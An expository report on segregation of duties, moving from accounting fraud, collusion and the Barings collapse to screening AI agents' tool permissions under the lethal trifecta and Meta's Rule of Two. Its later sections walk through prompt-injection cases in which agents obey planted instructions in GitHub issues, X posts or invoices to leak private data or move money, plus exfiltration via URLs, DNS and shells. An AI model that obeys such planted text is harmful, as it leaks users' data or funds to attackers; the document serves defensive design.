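Software that can't link a user's accounts checks each account's permissions separately, and every account may pass even if together they give the user a toxic combination. For example, an employee might create vendors in SAP as "rpatel" and release payments in SWIFT as "patel_r". The software would treat these accounts as two people with one harmless permission each, and adding more rules would not help.

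The bank's inconsistent IDs caused visible errors, but an ID that happened to match another employee's would have loaded without an error and given that employee's record the wrong permissions. The team also introduced incorrect entries when it prepared the data files by hand, and corrected them as it found them. Pandya does not say how the team could tell when it had found them all. A sensible check would be to compare the number of accounts and permissions in each system with the number loaded, and to investigate every account without an identified owner.

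Some accounts have no single owner. Compact describes system users, accounts that one system uses to connect to another or to run scheduled jobs. If several employees can give instructions through such an account, each of them effectively has the account's permissions. AI agents often work through accounts like these and may have access to several, so a reviewer would need to find them all before screening the agent.

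### Collusion

Segregation-of-duties software examines one person at a time. If one employee can create vendors and another can pay them, both pass the check, but they can still commit fraud together.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds that they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organizations they worked for, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Collusion was common, and the larger groups caused larger losses:

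| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

The partner in a fraud is often an outsider. When ACFE asked who else had taken part, other employees made up 48% of the answers, vendors 29% and customers 11%. Median losses were also higher with vendors ($240,000) or customers ($372,000) than with other employees ($200,000). A vendor has no permissions in the company's accounting system, so even a rule set that compared pairs of employees would not detect a purchasing manager who approves a friend's inflated invoices.

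ACFE's data does not include frauds that never happened, so it cannot show that separation fails in half of all cases. Some people who colluded may have needed a partner only because the company had divided the duties, while others who would have needed one may have given up. The data also does not show that adding a partner makes a fraud larger. ACFE suggests that groups are better at getting around controls, which is plausible, but a large scheme may also need more people to carry it out.

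Companies can make collusion harder to sustain by moving staff between jobs or requiring them to take vacations, because a colluder's replacement might notice the fraud. Only 27% of the organizations in ACFE's study did this, and their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 at the others. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A company that relies on dividing duties therefore also depends on its employees' willingness to report one another.

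### Override, emergency access and exceptions

An override occurs when somebody sets aside an existing control. For example, a finance director might tell a clerk to approve an invoice without reading it. The clerk and the director still have separate permissions, so their access doesn't violate the rule set. In the Amazon fraud, Wortham's subordinates entered fake vendors because their manager told them to. Without permission to approve vendors, Wortham might just have told a subordinate to approve them too.

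ACFE asked investigators to name the main control weakness behind each fraud. They named a lack of internal controls in a third of cases, an override of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. Overrides accounted for a similar share, 19% or 20%, whether the perpetrator was an ordinary employee, a manager, or an owner or executive, although people usually associate them with senior managers. An ordinary employee might override a control by borrowing a colleague's password to give the second approval.

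Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000 and lasted a median of 23 months, compared with $50,000 and 8 months for frauds by employees. These figures include frauds without an override of controls, and executives also have access to more money. Still, the figures suggest that whoever reviews an executive's transactions should not report to that executive.

Some organizations also combine duties on purpose for emergencies. Compact describes emergency accounts, which staff use in a disaster and often have wider access than normal accounts. A company may need one to repair a failed payroll run overnight, when nobody is available to give a second approval. The usual precaution is to lend out the account for a short time, log everything the borrower does and have somebody else read the log. If nobody reads it, the company has given one person a toxic combination without checking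 how they used it.

Ordinary exceptions can lose their value in a similar way, because a reviewer with several hundred conflicts to clear may start approving them out of habit. Incomplete reports can also confuse reviewers. In the older software that Mastering SAP describes, the ordinary conflict report left out compensating controls assigned to organizational rules, so two reviewers could disagree about whether a conflict had a control. Setting an expiry date for each exception forces somebody to justify it again, but a justification can sound reasonable and still be wrong, as it was at Barings.

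### The collapse of Barings

Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on February 26, 1995, because of losses at a subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore, where Nick Leeson was both general manager and head trader. The Board of Banking Supervision published the official inquiry's findings that July in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, the UK's finance minister, summarized them for Parliament the same day (Hansard, 1995).

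Leeson was authorized to profit from small price differences between futures exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. This should have carried little risk, because each purchase on one exchange would offset a sale on the other. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), he instead made unauthorized bets on Japanese share and bond prices for about two and a half years. The hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. They had reached £827 million when Barings collapsed, more than twice the group's recorded capital of about £350 million.

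Leeson traded with the bank's money and also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for the trades. He could hide the losses because he controlled the records that should have exposed what he was doing. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, he altered the number and details of his transactions and moved losses into secret accounts.

London could have provided an independent check, since most of the money to cover the losses came from there. But Barings sent it without verifying Leeson's requests or comparing them with his trading positions. According to Hansard, managers generally believed they were lending the money to clients. They did not ask why they were apparently lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. They also accepted very high profits from a business they thought was almost free of risk.

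Several people had seen warning signs. In March 1992 James Bax, the managing director in Singapore, wrote that Barings was in danger of "setting up a structure which subsequently proves disastrous", according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). In January 1995 officials at the Singapore exchange repeatedly raised concerns about Barings' margin calls (the exchange's demands for cash to cover possible losses), which were far larger than the market was used to. The Independent reported that the group treasurer, Tony Hawes, was increasingly worried that month because nobody had reconciled the Singapore accounts. However, the subsidiary's external auditor judged its controls satisfactory for 1994.

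The clearest warning came from Barings' own internal auditors, who reviewed the Singapore office in the summer of 1994. The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* quotes their audit, which called Leeson's dual role a "significant general risk". But the audit accepted that he must stay closely involved in both the front and back offices because the back office lacked experienced senior staff, and it warned that losing him to a competitor would hurt profits. Its advice was less firm than Clarke suggested when he told Parliament that the auditors had recommended taking the back office away from Leeson and that Barings had not done so. The auditors found the conflict but, at least in part, excused it for reasons that many small offices could give.

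A court later disqualified three Barings directors from running companies for four to six years. The judge criticized them for leaving Leeson in full control of both offices and for not investigating his growing requests for money, according to the University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*. The judge held that directors may delegate a task but must still supervise it. No one at Barings had accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities during 1994, partly because he reported to several managers.

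The inquiry blamed the collapse on more than the missing separation of duties. Clarke said that Leeson could not have built up such large positions under an effective system of management, financial and operating controls. A separate back office might have revealed the losses early, but so might a proper check in London. The inquiry lacked some evidence because Leeson declined to cooperate and legal obstacles kept documents in Singapore, and the board could not establish his motives or whether he had acted alone.

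Barings also had little time to act once the losses grew. The Independent reported that inspectors appointed by Singapore's government concluded Barings could probably have averted the collapse until February 1995, because the losses at the end of January were only a quarter of the final total. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that a quarter of the gross losses came on a single day. Internal auditors had described the problem months earlier, when correcting it would have cost far less.

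### How good is the evidence that separation works?

Barings shows how combining duties can help somebody conceal losses, but one case can't show how much fraud separation prevents. ACFE's data covers many more cases, and each of the 18 controls in it was associated with a lower median loss. The difference was largest for management review, with a median loss of $84,000 in organizations that had it and $186,000 in those that didn't. The median fraud lasted 10 months with management review and 18 months without it.

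Segregation of duties is not one of the 18 controls, so these figures provide little direct evidence about it. Management review is a common compensating control, so its result is encouraging for organizations that can't separate every duty. But organizations that review transactions carefully probably differ in other ways too. For instance, 79% of organizations with at least 100 employees had management review, compared with 41% of smaller ones. Some of the difference in losses may come from size, better-trained staff or other controls.

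ACFE's data also includes only frauds that somebody discovered and investigated. A control that prevented all fraud would leave no cases to count, and one that exposed many small frauds could lower the median loss without preventing any. The data can therefore suggest that a control limits losses once a fraud has begun, but it can't show how many frauds the control prevents.

The answers about control weaknesses have a different problem, because investigators gave them after they knew about the fraud. Once somebody has used a gap in controls to steal, the gap looks like the cause, and nobody interviews the organizations that had the same gap and lost nothing. A study that found more fraud or accounting errors at companies with segregation-of-duties weaknesses would have a similar problem, because auditors may look harder for weaknesses after they find an error, and a badly run company may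 have both.

A stronger test would follow similar organizations as some separated their duties, and record every loss, including those from honest mistakes. A company could compare its offices with more confidence if it introduced the change office by office, in random order. Even then, serious frauds are rare enough that the study would need many offices or many years. The effect of separating an AI agent's tools should be much easier to measure, because testers can run the agent through the same task thousands of times with different permissions.

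### What more rules can repair

A company can add rules to cover a missing action, an unlisted custom transaction or an overlooked conflict between two systems, but each new rule may also cause false alarms. If the company uses filters to remove them, it may also hide some of the conflicts the new rules were meant to catch. It should therefore test every filter on a user known to have the conflict, such as Billy White.

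Segregation-of-duties rules work only if accurate data links each person's accounts. A company can add a rule against creating vendors in one system and paying them in another, but the software will not apply it to an employee whose two accounts appear to belong to different people.

Rules can make collusion harder, but they can't eliminate it. If a company forbade any two employees from having a toxic combination between them, it would prohibit ordinary work, because departments deliberately have one employee create vendors and another pay them. The company can instead divide a task among three people, so that all three must cooperate to abuse it. Somebody is then more likely to refuse or report the others, though 31% of ACFE's cases involved at least three perpetrators.

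Preventing an override or a badly judged exception requires someone who is independent of the person making it and has the authority to stop them. At Barings, internal auditors had already told management that the same person should not trade and settle the same accounts, so a rule against it would only have repeated their advice.

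## Which combinations of agent permissions are known to be dangerous?

The best-known rules for AI agents are far shorter than an accounting rule set. One identifies a single dangerous combination of three properties, and another allows an agent any two of three properties. Both are mainly about prompt injection. Neither covers the conflicts that fill accounting rule sets, such as preparing and approving the same payment, although agents can have those too.

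### The lethal trifecta

The first rule comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns users against giving one agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data to the attacker

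An outsider needs all three parts of the trifecta (untrusted content, private data and external communication) to steal data through an agent. If the agent reads only trusted material, the attacker can't give it instructions. Without private data, there is nothing to steal. Without external communication, the agent might collect the data but couldn't send it to the attacker. The trifecta is therefore a minimal toxic combination for this kind of theft. Some other leaks require fewer permissions. For example, an agent that reads only trusted material can still email a confidential file to the wrong person by mistake.

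A reviewer can't apply the rule by counting tools, because one tool may supply several of the properties. Permission to read a mailbox supplies two, since the mailbox contains private messages and anyone can send an email to it. Permission to send email supplies the third. A tool that fetches web pages can also supply two, because a page may contain instructions, and the agent can send data out in the web address it requests. Willison (2026) points out that ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude combine such a tool with private memories of earlier conversations. Anthropic had designed the tool to prevent data theft, but Ayush Paul found a flaw in the design.

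External communication is probably the hardest property to identify because it includes actions such as loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, September 2026) reported weaknesses in Salesforce's business agents that exposed customer records to prompt injection. The data could leave through DNS, the system computers use to look up web addresses. A reviewer who listed only the agent's messaging tools would miss that route, just as accounting rules can omit a second way to change a vendor's bank details.

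Several companies sell filters that try to recognize prompt injections, but Willison argues that stopping 95% of attacks isn't good enough. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes how 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses. Attacks that adapted to each defense beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had originally reported almost no successful attacks. The trifecta rule therefore limits what a hijacked agent can do, instead of relying on a filter to prevent the hijacking.

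Vendors have usually fixed such problems in their own products by blocking the agent's way of sending data out. They can't do this for people who assemble their own agents, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. Programs called MCP servers provide these tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, email, a customer support system and project-tracking tools. Each connection is useful for daily work, but the manager may not notice that an instruction hidden in a support ticket could now make the agent take data from the warehouse and email it out.

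### A leak with nothing broken

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers its own MCP server. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, showed that an agent using this server could leak private information. The agent had three relevant permissions: it could read issues (reports that anyone can post on a public project), read the user's private projects, and propose changes to a public project, where anyone could see them.

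Using its own demonstration projects, Invariant Labs posted an issue containing instructions, then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, copied private information, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, into a public proposal. Nobody had tampered with the tools, and Invariant Labs attributed the leak to the way agents combine them, not to a flaw in the server's code. By default, the software asked the user to approve each action, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

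Invariant Labs recommends, among other remedies, limiting the agent to one project per session. This reverses the accounting rule that duties conflict only when they involve the same asset. The GitHub agent could do little harm by reading and writing in the same project. The danger came from reading in a private project and writing in a public one, so a filter that ignored combinations across different assets would have missed it.

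In August 2025 GitHub (2025) announced a safeguard that scans tool calls involving public projects for secrets such as credentials. This closes a common route for stealing passwords, but the scan can miss private information that doesn't look like a credential, such as a salary. In July 2026 the security company Noma demonstrated a similar leak in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the agent could read issues, post comments, and read other public and private projects in the organization. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub had guardrails against such leaks, but that a small change in wording got past them. Both GitHub cases were demonstrations, so they show that the combination is exploitable but aren't evidence that anyone lost data.

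### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta, the owner of Facebook, published a broader rule on October 31, 2025. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

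Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for instance by deleting a file or making a payment. A session ends when the agent starts again with a fresh context window that contains none of the text it has read so far. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. In the notation of Colantonio and colleagues, the rule is the constraint ⟨{A, B, C}, 3⟩ with a compensating control for exceptions.

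Meta's example is an assistant that summarizes a user's email and sends replies. The developer can remove A (untrusted input) by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, so it misses email from strangers. Running it in a test environment without real data removes B (access to private data), but makes it useless for the user's actual email. To remove C (the ability to communicate externally), the developer can limit it to trusted recipients or have a person check every draft, though checking drafts slows replies.

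Meta's main addition to the trifecta is state change. Willison praised this addition because the trifecta covers only data theft, whereas prompt injection can cause other harm. An agent that reads suppliers' invoices and edits their bank details could redirect a payment without revealing anything confidential. If the agent couldn't communicate externally, it would pass the trifecta rule but still have all three of Meta's properties.

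Meta's rule also applies to sessions, so it is closer to dynamic than static separation. An agent may hold permissions for all three properties as long as it never has them together in one session. Meta even allows an agent to switch partway through a session, for example by researching a question on the web and then permanently giving up external communication before it opens internal systems. A static screen would flag this agent because its full permission set includes all three properties. Meta's more flexible rule needs software that reliably enforces the switch.

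Dangerous combinations are harder to spot in agents that keep notes between sessions. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar warns that a planted instruction saved in an agent's memory returns every time the agent loads that memory. In an annotated copy of *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own memory. If it doesn't, each session could appear to comply with the rule even if the agent saved an instruction from a web page on Monday and followed it on Tuesday, when its own notes were the only untrusted text it read.

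Meta warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms an action without reading the warning. The rule also doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, and Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

### Can two properties be enough?

Willison called the rule the best practical advice available, but soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. He argued that an agent that reads untrustworthy material (A) and can change state (C) may do harm even without access to anything private.

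A theft in May 2026 supports this. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how a message on the social network X tricked two AI agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000. The X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, controlled the wallet, and a second agent, Bankrbot, carried out the transfer. The attacker needed no secret information, only agents that would read a public message and could move money.

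BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that shortly before the theft, the attacker gave the wallet a digital token that unlocked its transfer tools. The attacker had therefore supplied the last permission in the combination, and the agent would have passed a review done before then. The founder of Bankr, the service behind the wallet, said about 80% of the money had come back.

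The Rule of Two can be defended here, since property B includes sensitive systems as well as private data, and a wallet containing that much money is surely sensitive. On this reading, the agents had all three properties and broke the rule. But the rule then protects people only if a reviewer can tell in advance which systems are sensitive, and a case at Cline, which makes a coding agent, suggests that this can be difficult.

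In December 2025 Cline set up a different agent to sort the issues on its GitHub project. The agent read text from any GitHub user and could run commands. It could read the project's code but not change it, and Willison (2026) notes that it had no access to the credentials for publishing new releases. A reviewer could reasonably have recorded A and C but not B. However, the agent shared temporary storage with another automated process that used those credentials, so someone who hijacked the agent could tamper with files the other process would later load.

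According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026, but Cline removed the agent only after Khan made it public on February 9. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active. On February 17 someone used the exposed credential to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program, which was available for about eight hours. The only change was an instruction to install another, legitimate program, and Cline found that nobody had accessed users' data.

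Cline's slow response and the mistake with the credential contributed to this incident along with the permissions, but the agent and the storage both worked as designed. A list of the agent's own permissions would not have shown that it could reach the publishing credentials, which is the problem of indirect access that Saltzer and Schroeder raised.

Someone who accepts Willison's objection could add the constraint ⟨{A, C}, 2⟩, which forbids any agent from having both. This would make the Rule of Two redundant, because every agent with all three properties also has A and C. It would also rule out one of Meta's examples, a research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms without access to private data. In the update to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison concedes that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. A reviewer could compromise by requiring supervision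 for A and C only when the changes would be harmful or hard to reverse.

### Conflicts carried over from accounting

Some combinations of permissions are dangerous even without an attacker. For example, an agent might prepare payments from a company's own purchase orders and also approve them. It reads nothing untrusted, so it passes the trifecta rule and the Rule of Two. But if it misreads $1,250.00 as $125,000, it will prepare the wrong payment and may well approve it. An accounting rule set would flag this combination and require someone else to approve the payment.

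Ferroni's and GAO's rules for IT staff apply just as easily to agents. McKerchar similarly argues that an agent may propose a new tool or wider access, but a person must approve the change before it takes effect. *AuthorityLens* (2026) comes closest to a general method for such conflicts. It examines, in a banking example, which groups of principals can jointly bring about an outcome.

| Combination | Likely harm | Does it need a planted instruction? |
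|---|---|---|
| Private data, untrusted content, external communication | Theft of data | Yes |
| Untrusted content, state change | Unwanted payments, deletions or releases | Yes |
| Preparing and approving a payment | False or mistaken payments | No |
| Writing and releasing software | Faulty software reaches users | No |
| Proposing and approving new permissions | The agent gains access that nobody else reviewed | No |

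The first two combinations describe how information moves, with an instruction coming in from outside and data or an action going out. The other three describe duties that are dangerous to combine because nobody else checks the work. An accounting rule set would probably miss the GitHub leak, because an accountant would not think to separate reading issues from proposing changes. A company whose agents handle money therefore needs both kinds of rule.

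Accounting rules mainly guard against dishonest employees, whereas the trifecta rule is meant to prevent harm even if an agent obeys anyone who can get an instruction to it. The order of the agent's actions also matters. An agent that sends its last message before it reads anything untrusted can't leak data at an attacker's request, even if it had all three properties at some point. For this reason, Invariant Labs (2025), whose scanner looks for such combinations, analyzes "toxic flows", which are sequences of tool uses, as well as the tools themselves.

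The rules for agents can be few because each property covers many tools, just as a function in SAP covers many transactions. Most of the work is deciding which tools have which property. The rules are also likely to need many exceptions, because McKerchar observes that users want agents to read their data, understand outside information and take action, which is nearly the trifecta.

### How common are these combinations?

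The most direct academic count comes from *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers to find those that could take in outside text, read private data or send text out. A language model classified each tool from its description, and three reviewers checked the results. The researchers then ran the tools, where possible with fake secrets, to see what they actually did.

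Judging by their descriptions, 5,666 tools might have at least one of the three properties. The tests confirmed 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of all the tools studied. Among the confirmed tools, 487 could take in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send text out. The trifecta rule would therefore cover 487 × 406 × 190, or about 37.6 million, combinations of one tool from each group, including a few in which the same tool appears more than once. The confirmed count may be too low, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers couldn't easily obtain, and others needed complicated software to run.

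At least one confirmed tool appeared on 370 servers (27.2%), but only two servers supplied all three properties. Reviewing servers one at a time would therefore clear almost all of them of the trifecta. The risk grows when a user connects several servers. Based on Zhao and colleagues' totals, a user who connected five of these servers at random would have about a 5% chance of assembling all three properties, and with ten servers the chance would be about 21%. The true figures could be much higher, because real users pick tools that work well together and their agents may already be able to browse the web or read files.

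The combination doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. Zhao and colleagues built ten sets of three tools and attacked each set ten times, letting the agent act without approval. Nine sets leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The set that never leaked combined reading web pages, reading work plans and naming a music collection. The researchers concluded that attacks work better when the tools have related purposes.

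The choice of model also made a large difference. In a further test of one set of tools, all 75 attempts against GPT-5 and all 75 against Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed, while most of those against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded. But the test used only three fixed prompts, and an attacker who adapted to the model might do better.

A larger study, *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), searched the code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools for security flaws. Its software produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools on the same server. In one example, a tool refuses to run certain dangerous commands but doesn't check for them inside files. A second tool can write a forbidden command into a file, which the first tool will then run.

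Zha and colleagues checked 20 of these reported chains by hand and confirmed 19. In all 19, running the last tool by itself did not cause the harm, so testing that tool alone would have missed the problem. Twenty is a small sample, though, and the 31% figure is a share of the software's reports, not of servers or agents.

Neither study examined the agents people use, so neither shows what share of them have all three parts of the trifecta. To measure that share, a researcher would have to inspect working configurations, including the agent's built-in permissions and the data each connection reaches. McKerchar wrote in 2026 that the most prominent examples of attacks were still research demonstrations, but cited a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious prompt injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

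## How can an agent's permission set be screened before it is deployed?

A reviewer can screen an agent much as software screens an employee's access. The reviewer lists the agent's tools, labels what each one can do, writes rules about which combinations to forbid, checks the labels against the rules, and decides what to do about any matches. A spreadsheet can do the matching, so most errors come from the list and the labels.

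Suppose a company wants an agent to handle its accounts payable. The agent has six tools, which let it read the inbox for invoices, read the vendor file to check them, fetch web pages to look up unfamiliar suppliers, edit vendor bank details when a supplier changes banks, schedule payments, and send email to answer suppliers' questions. Each tool has an obvious purpose, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would probably approve all six.

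### Listing and labeling the tools

The list should include everything the agent can do, which may be more than anyone intended. Microsoft advises teams to decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two. If the accounts-payable agent logs in as the finance manager, its permission set includes everything the finance manager can do, even if only six tools are listed.

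A single connection may also provide several tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes approving a familiar service from approving every action it offers, since searching a company's support tickets is less risky than changing them. The guide recommends an inventory that records each capability's owner, its expected effect and the deployments that may use it. Reading the vendor file and editing bank details therefore need separate rows in that inventory, even if one accounting system provides both.

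The reviewer then labels each tool with the three properties of the lethal trifecta:

| Tool | Untrusted input | Private data | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | Yes | Yes | |
| Fetch web page | Yes | | Yes |
| Read vendor file | | Yes | |
| Edit vendor bank details | | | |
| Schedule payment | | | |
| Send email | | | Yes |

The two tools that control the company's money have no labels because an attacker doesn't need them to steal data, so they need a separate rule.

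### Matching the tools against the rules

The three-part rule forbids an agent from having all three labels among its tools. Each label belongs to two tools, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose one tool for each:

| Untrusted input | Private data | Outbound channel | Toxic pairs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Inbox | Email | Inbox and email |
| Inbox | Inbox | Web | Inbox and web |
| Inbox | Vendor file | Email | Inbox and email |
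| Inbox | Vendor file | Web | Inbox and web; web and vendor file |
| Web | Inbox | Email | Inbox and email; inbox and web |
| Web | Inbox | Web | Inbox and web |
| Web | Vendor file | Email | Web and vendor file |
| Web | Vendor file | Web | Web and vendor file |

Every triple includes at least one pair of tools that has all three labels by itself. The eight triples therefore reduce to three minimal toxic combinations:

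- **Inbox and email.** A false invoice tells the agent to forward recent messages to the attacker.
- **Inbox and web.** The same invoice tells the agent to fetch a web address that contains the text of those messages.
- **Web and vendor file.** A supplier's website tells the agent to look up other suppliers' bank details and include them in the next address it fetches.

Limiting a warning to the permissions that together create the danger helps the reviewer choose a remedy. If a warning lists the inbox, the vendor file and email, the reviewer might remove the vendor file, but the agent could still read private messages and email them out.

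The accounting rule adds a fourth pair: editing bank details and scheduling payments. An agent with both permissions could enter a wrong account number and then send money to it, whether or not an attacker is involved.

### How many tools have to go?

To clear all four pairs, the company has to remove at least one tool from each. Three of the pairs share no tools: inbox with email, web with vendor file, and editing bank details with scheduling payments. The company must therefore remove at least three of the six tools it wanted the agent to have.

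There are eight ways to remove one tool from each of those three pairs, but two of them leave the agent with both the inbox and the web. The other six break up all four pairs. The most practical is probably to remove the web, email and the editing of bank details. The agent can then still read invoices, check them against the vendor file and schedule payments.

This smaller agent passes both rules, but it still reads messages from strangers and moves money, so a convincing false invoice could make it pay a thief. Meta's Rule of Two would flag it because it has all three of the properties the rule covers. Suppose the reviewer adds a rule that no agent may combine untrusted input with control over payments or bank details. This forbids four more pairs of tools, so the agent can keep at most one of the inbox, the web, editing bank details and scheduling payments. Removing three tools is still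 enough, but both ways of doing so remove the inbox, which an accounts-payable agent needs to read invoices.

The company can guard a tool instead of removing it, but this compensating control works only if it breaks the dangerous combination. For example, a person could approve each email before it goes out. The company could also limit web access to a fixed list of sites, such as a government business register, that no attacker can write to or receive requests at. To keep the inbox unguarded, the company would have to remove or guard all four tools that conflict with it: email, the web, editing bank details and scheduling payments. The agent would then read messages and propose actions for people to carry out.

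OpenAI's guide suggests judging a deployment by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before somebody else has to make a decision. If a person must release each payment, the most harm the agent can do through the payment tool is to propose a bad payment. The guide also warns that approving outgoing messages doesn't prevent disclosure through another permitted route. If a person checks the accounts-payable agent's emails but the web tool is unrestricted, the agent can still leak the inbox by putting its contents in a web address it requests.

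A reviewer who accepts a guard should record it with the pair of permissions it covers, the person who approved it and an expiry date. Otherwise, somebody may later remove a guard, such as an approval step, to save time without knowing that the agent passed screening because of it.

### Adding a shell

Suppose the company gives the agent a seventh tool, a shell, which runs commands on a computer. The agent can use it to download a web page, read any file that its account can open, and send data to another computer. The shell therefore has all three labels and is a toxic combination by itself, so the agent would not pass even without the other six tools.

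A rule set therefore needs to check single tools as well as combinations, as SAP's rule set does with its critical actions. The seven-tool agent would pass a check against the original four pairs only if at least four of its tools, including the shell, were removed.

Zhao and colleagues confirmed all three labels for only two of the MCP tools they studied. One was a command-execution tool, which they note could be used at any stage of an attack. Two seems low, because they classified 71 of the servers as command-execution servers. Some of those servers may run only a few fixed commands, but the method may also tend to miss general-purpose tools, whose descriptions don't list everything they can do.

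A company can guard a shell by running it on an isolated machine. Without network access, the shell can't download pages or send data, but it may still read private files and open attachments that the agent saved from the inbox. It would then conflict with email and the web. The shell would have no labels only if it also had no access to company data or saved attachments.

A shell can also get around the safeguards on other tools. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. For instance, if the password for the company's email account is on the same machine, the agent could use the shell to send an email that nobody has approved.

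### An earlier screen for phone apps

Researchers screened phone apps in this way long before companies used AI agents. *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel, 2009) presented Kirin, a security service for Android phones. Every Android app came with a file listing the permissions it requested. When a user tried to install an app, Kirin checked this file against nine rules.

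One rule prohibited a single permission, which let an app turn on debugging for other apps. Most of the others prohibited combinations of two or three permissions. For example, an app that could monitor the phone's state, record audio and use the internet might eavesdrop on calls. An app that could find the phone's location, use the internet and start whenever the phone started might track the phone's owner. Another rule prohibited apps from both receiving and writing text messages, because such an app might hide or alter incoming messages.

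Enck and colleagues tested the rules on 311 of the most popular apps in the official Android store. Ten apps broke at least one rule. On closer inspection, five had dangerous functions, and the other five had a reasonable need for the permissions. Half of the alarms were therefore arguably false, but a reviewer had to look closely at only about 3% of the apps. The test gives little evidence of how much malware the rules would miss, because popular apps from an official store are a poor sample of it.

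Kirin had a large advantage over a screen for agents because Android defined a fixed list of permissions and enforced them. An app without the internet permission, for example, could not open a connection itself. Agents' tools have no such list, so developers describe their tools in their own words and somebody has to work out which labels apply.

### Toxic flow analysis and Agent Scan

Toxic flow analysis, which Invariant Labs announced in July 2025, assumes that an agent may combine its tools in any way, so a reviewer must consider every subset of them. The accounts-payable agent's six tools have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and 20 tools would have more than a million. Checking for minimal toxic combinations makes this manageable, because any subset that contains a toxic pair is also toxic.

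Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes the method in two steps. The software first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, and records how far to trust each tool's output, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then looks for sequences that would cause a security violation and scores them. The analysis can use both agents' configurations and records of what they did in operation.

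Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* includes two rules. TF001 covers data leaks and is essentially the trifecta. TF002 covers an untrusted source combined with a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money. For the accounts-payable agent, TF001 would match the same three pairs as before, and TF002 would match scheduling payments combined with either the inbox or the web. Neither rule covers the combination of editing bank details and scheduling payments, so a company would have to add the accounting rule itself.

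Users can apply the method with a program called Agent Scan. According to Snyk, it searches a computer for the configuration files of agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, connects to their MCP servers and collects the descriptions of their tools. It also examines skills. It then sends the names and descriptions to Snyk for part of the analysis.

To get the descriptions, Agent Scan has to start any server that runs on the user's own computer by executing the commands in its configuration file. A malicious server could therefore do harm during the scan. The program asks for consent first, and Snyk recommends scanning untrusted servers on an isolated machine.

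Users can also whitelist a tool, which then appears in green even if the program detects a problem. This is convenient for tools somebody has already checked, but an auditor can't treat green as a pass without seeing the whitelist.

Snyk (2026) told customers at the RSA security conference that Agent Scan was available as an open preview. In June, Snyk (2026) announced a separate product that enforces rules while coding agents work. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an entry in the software consultancy Thoughtworks' regular technology survey, rated the method "Assess", meaning it is worth exploring. An April 2026 update kept the rating but strongly encouraged teams to use the method and named Agent Scan as a suitable tool.

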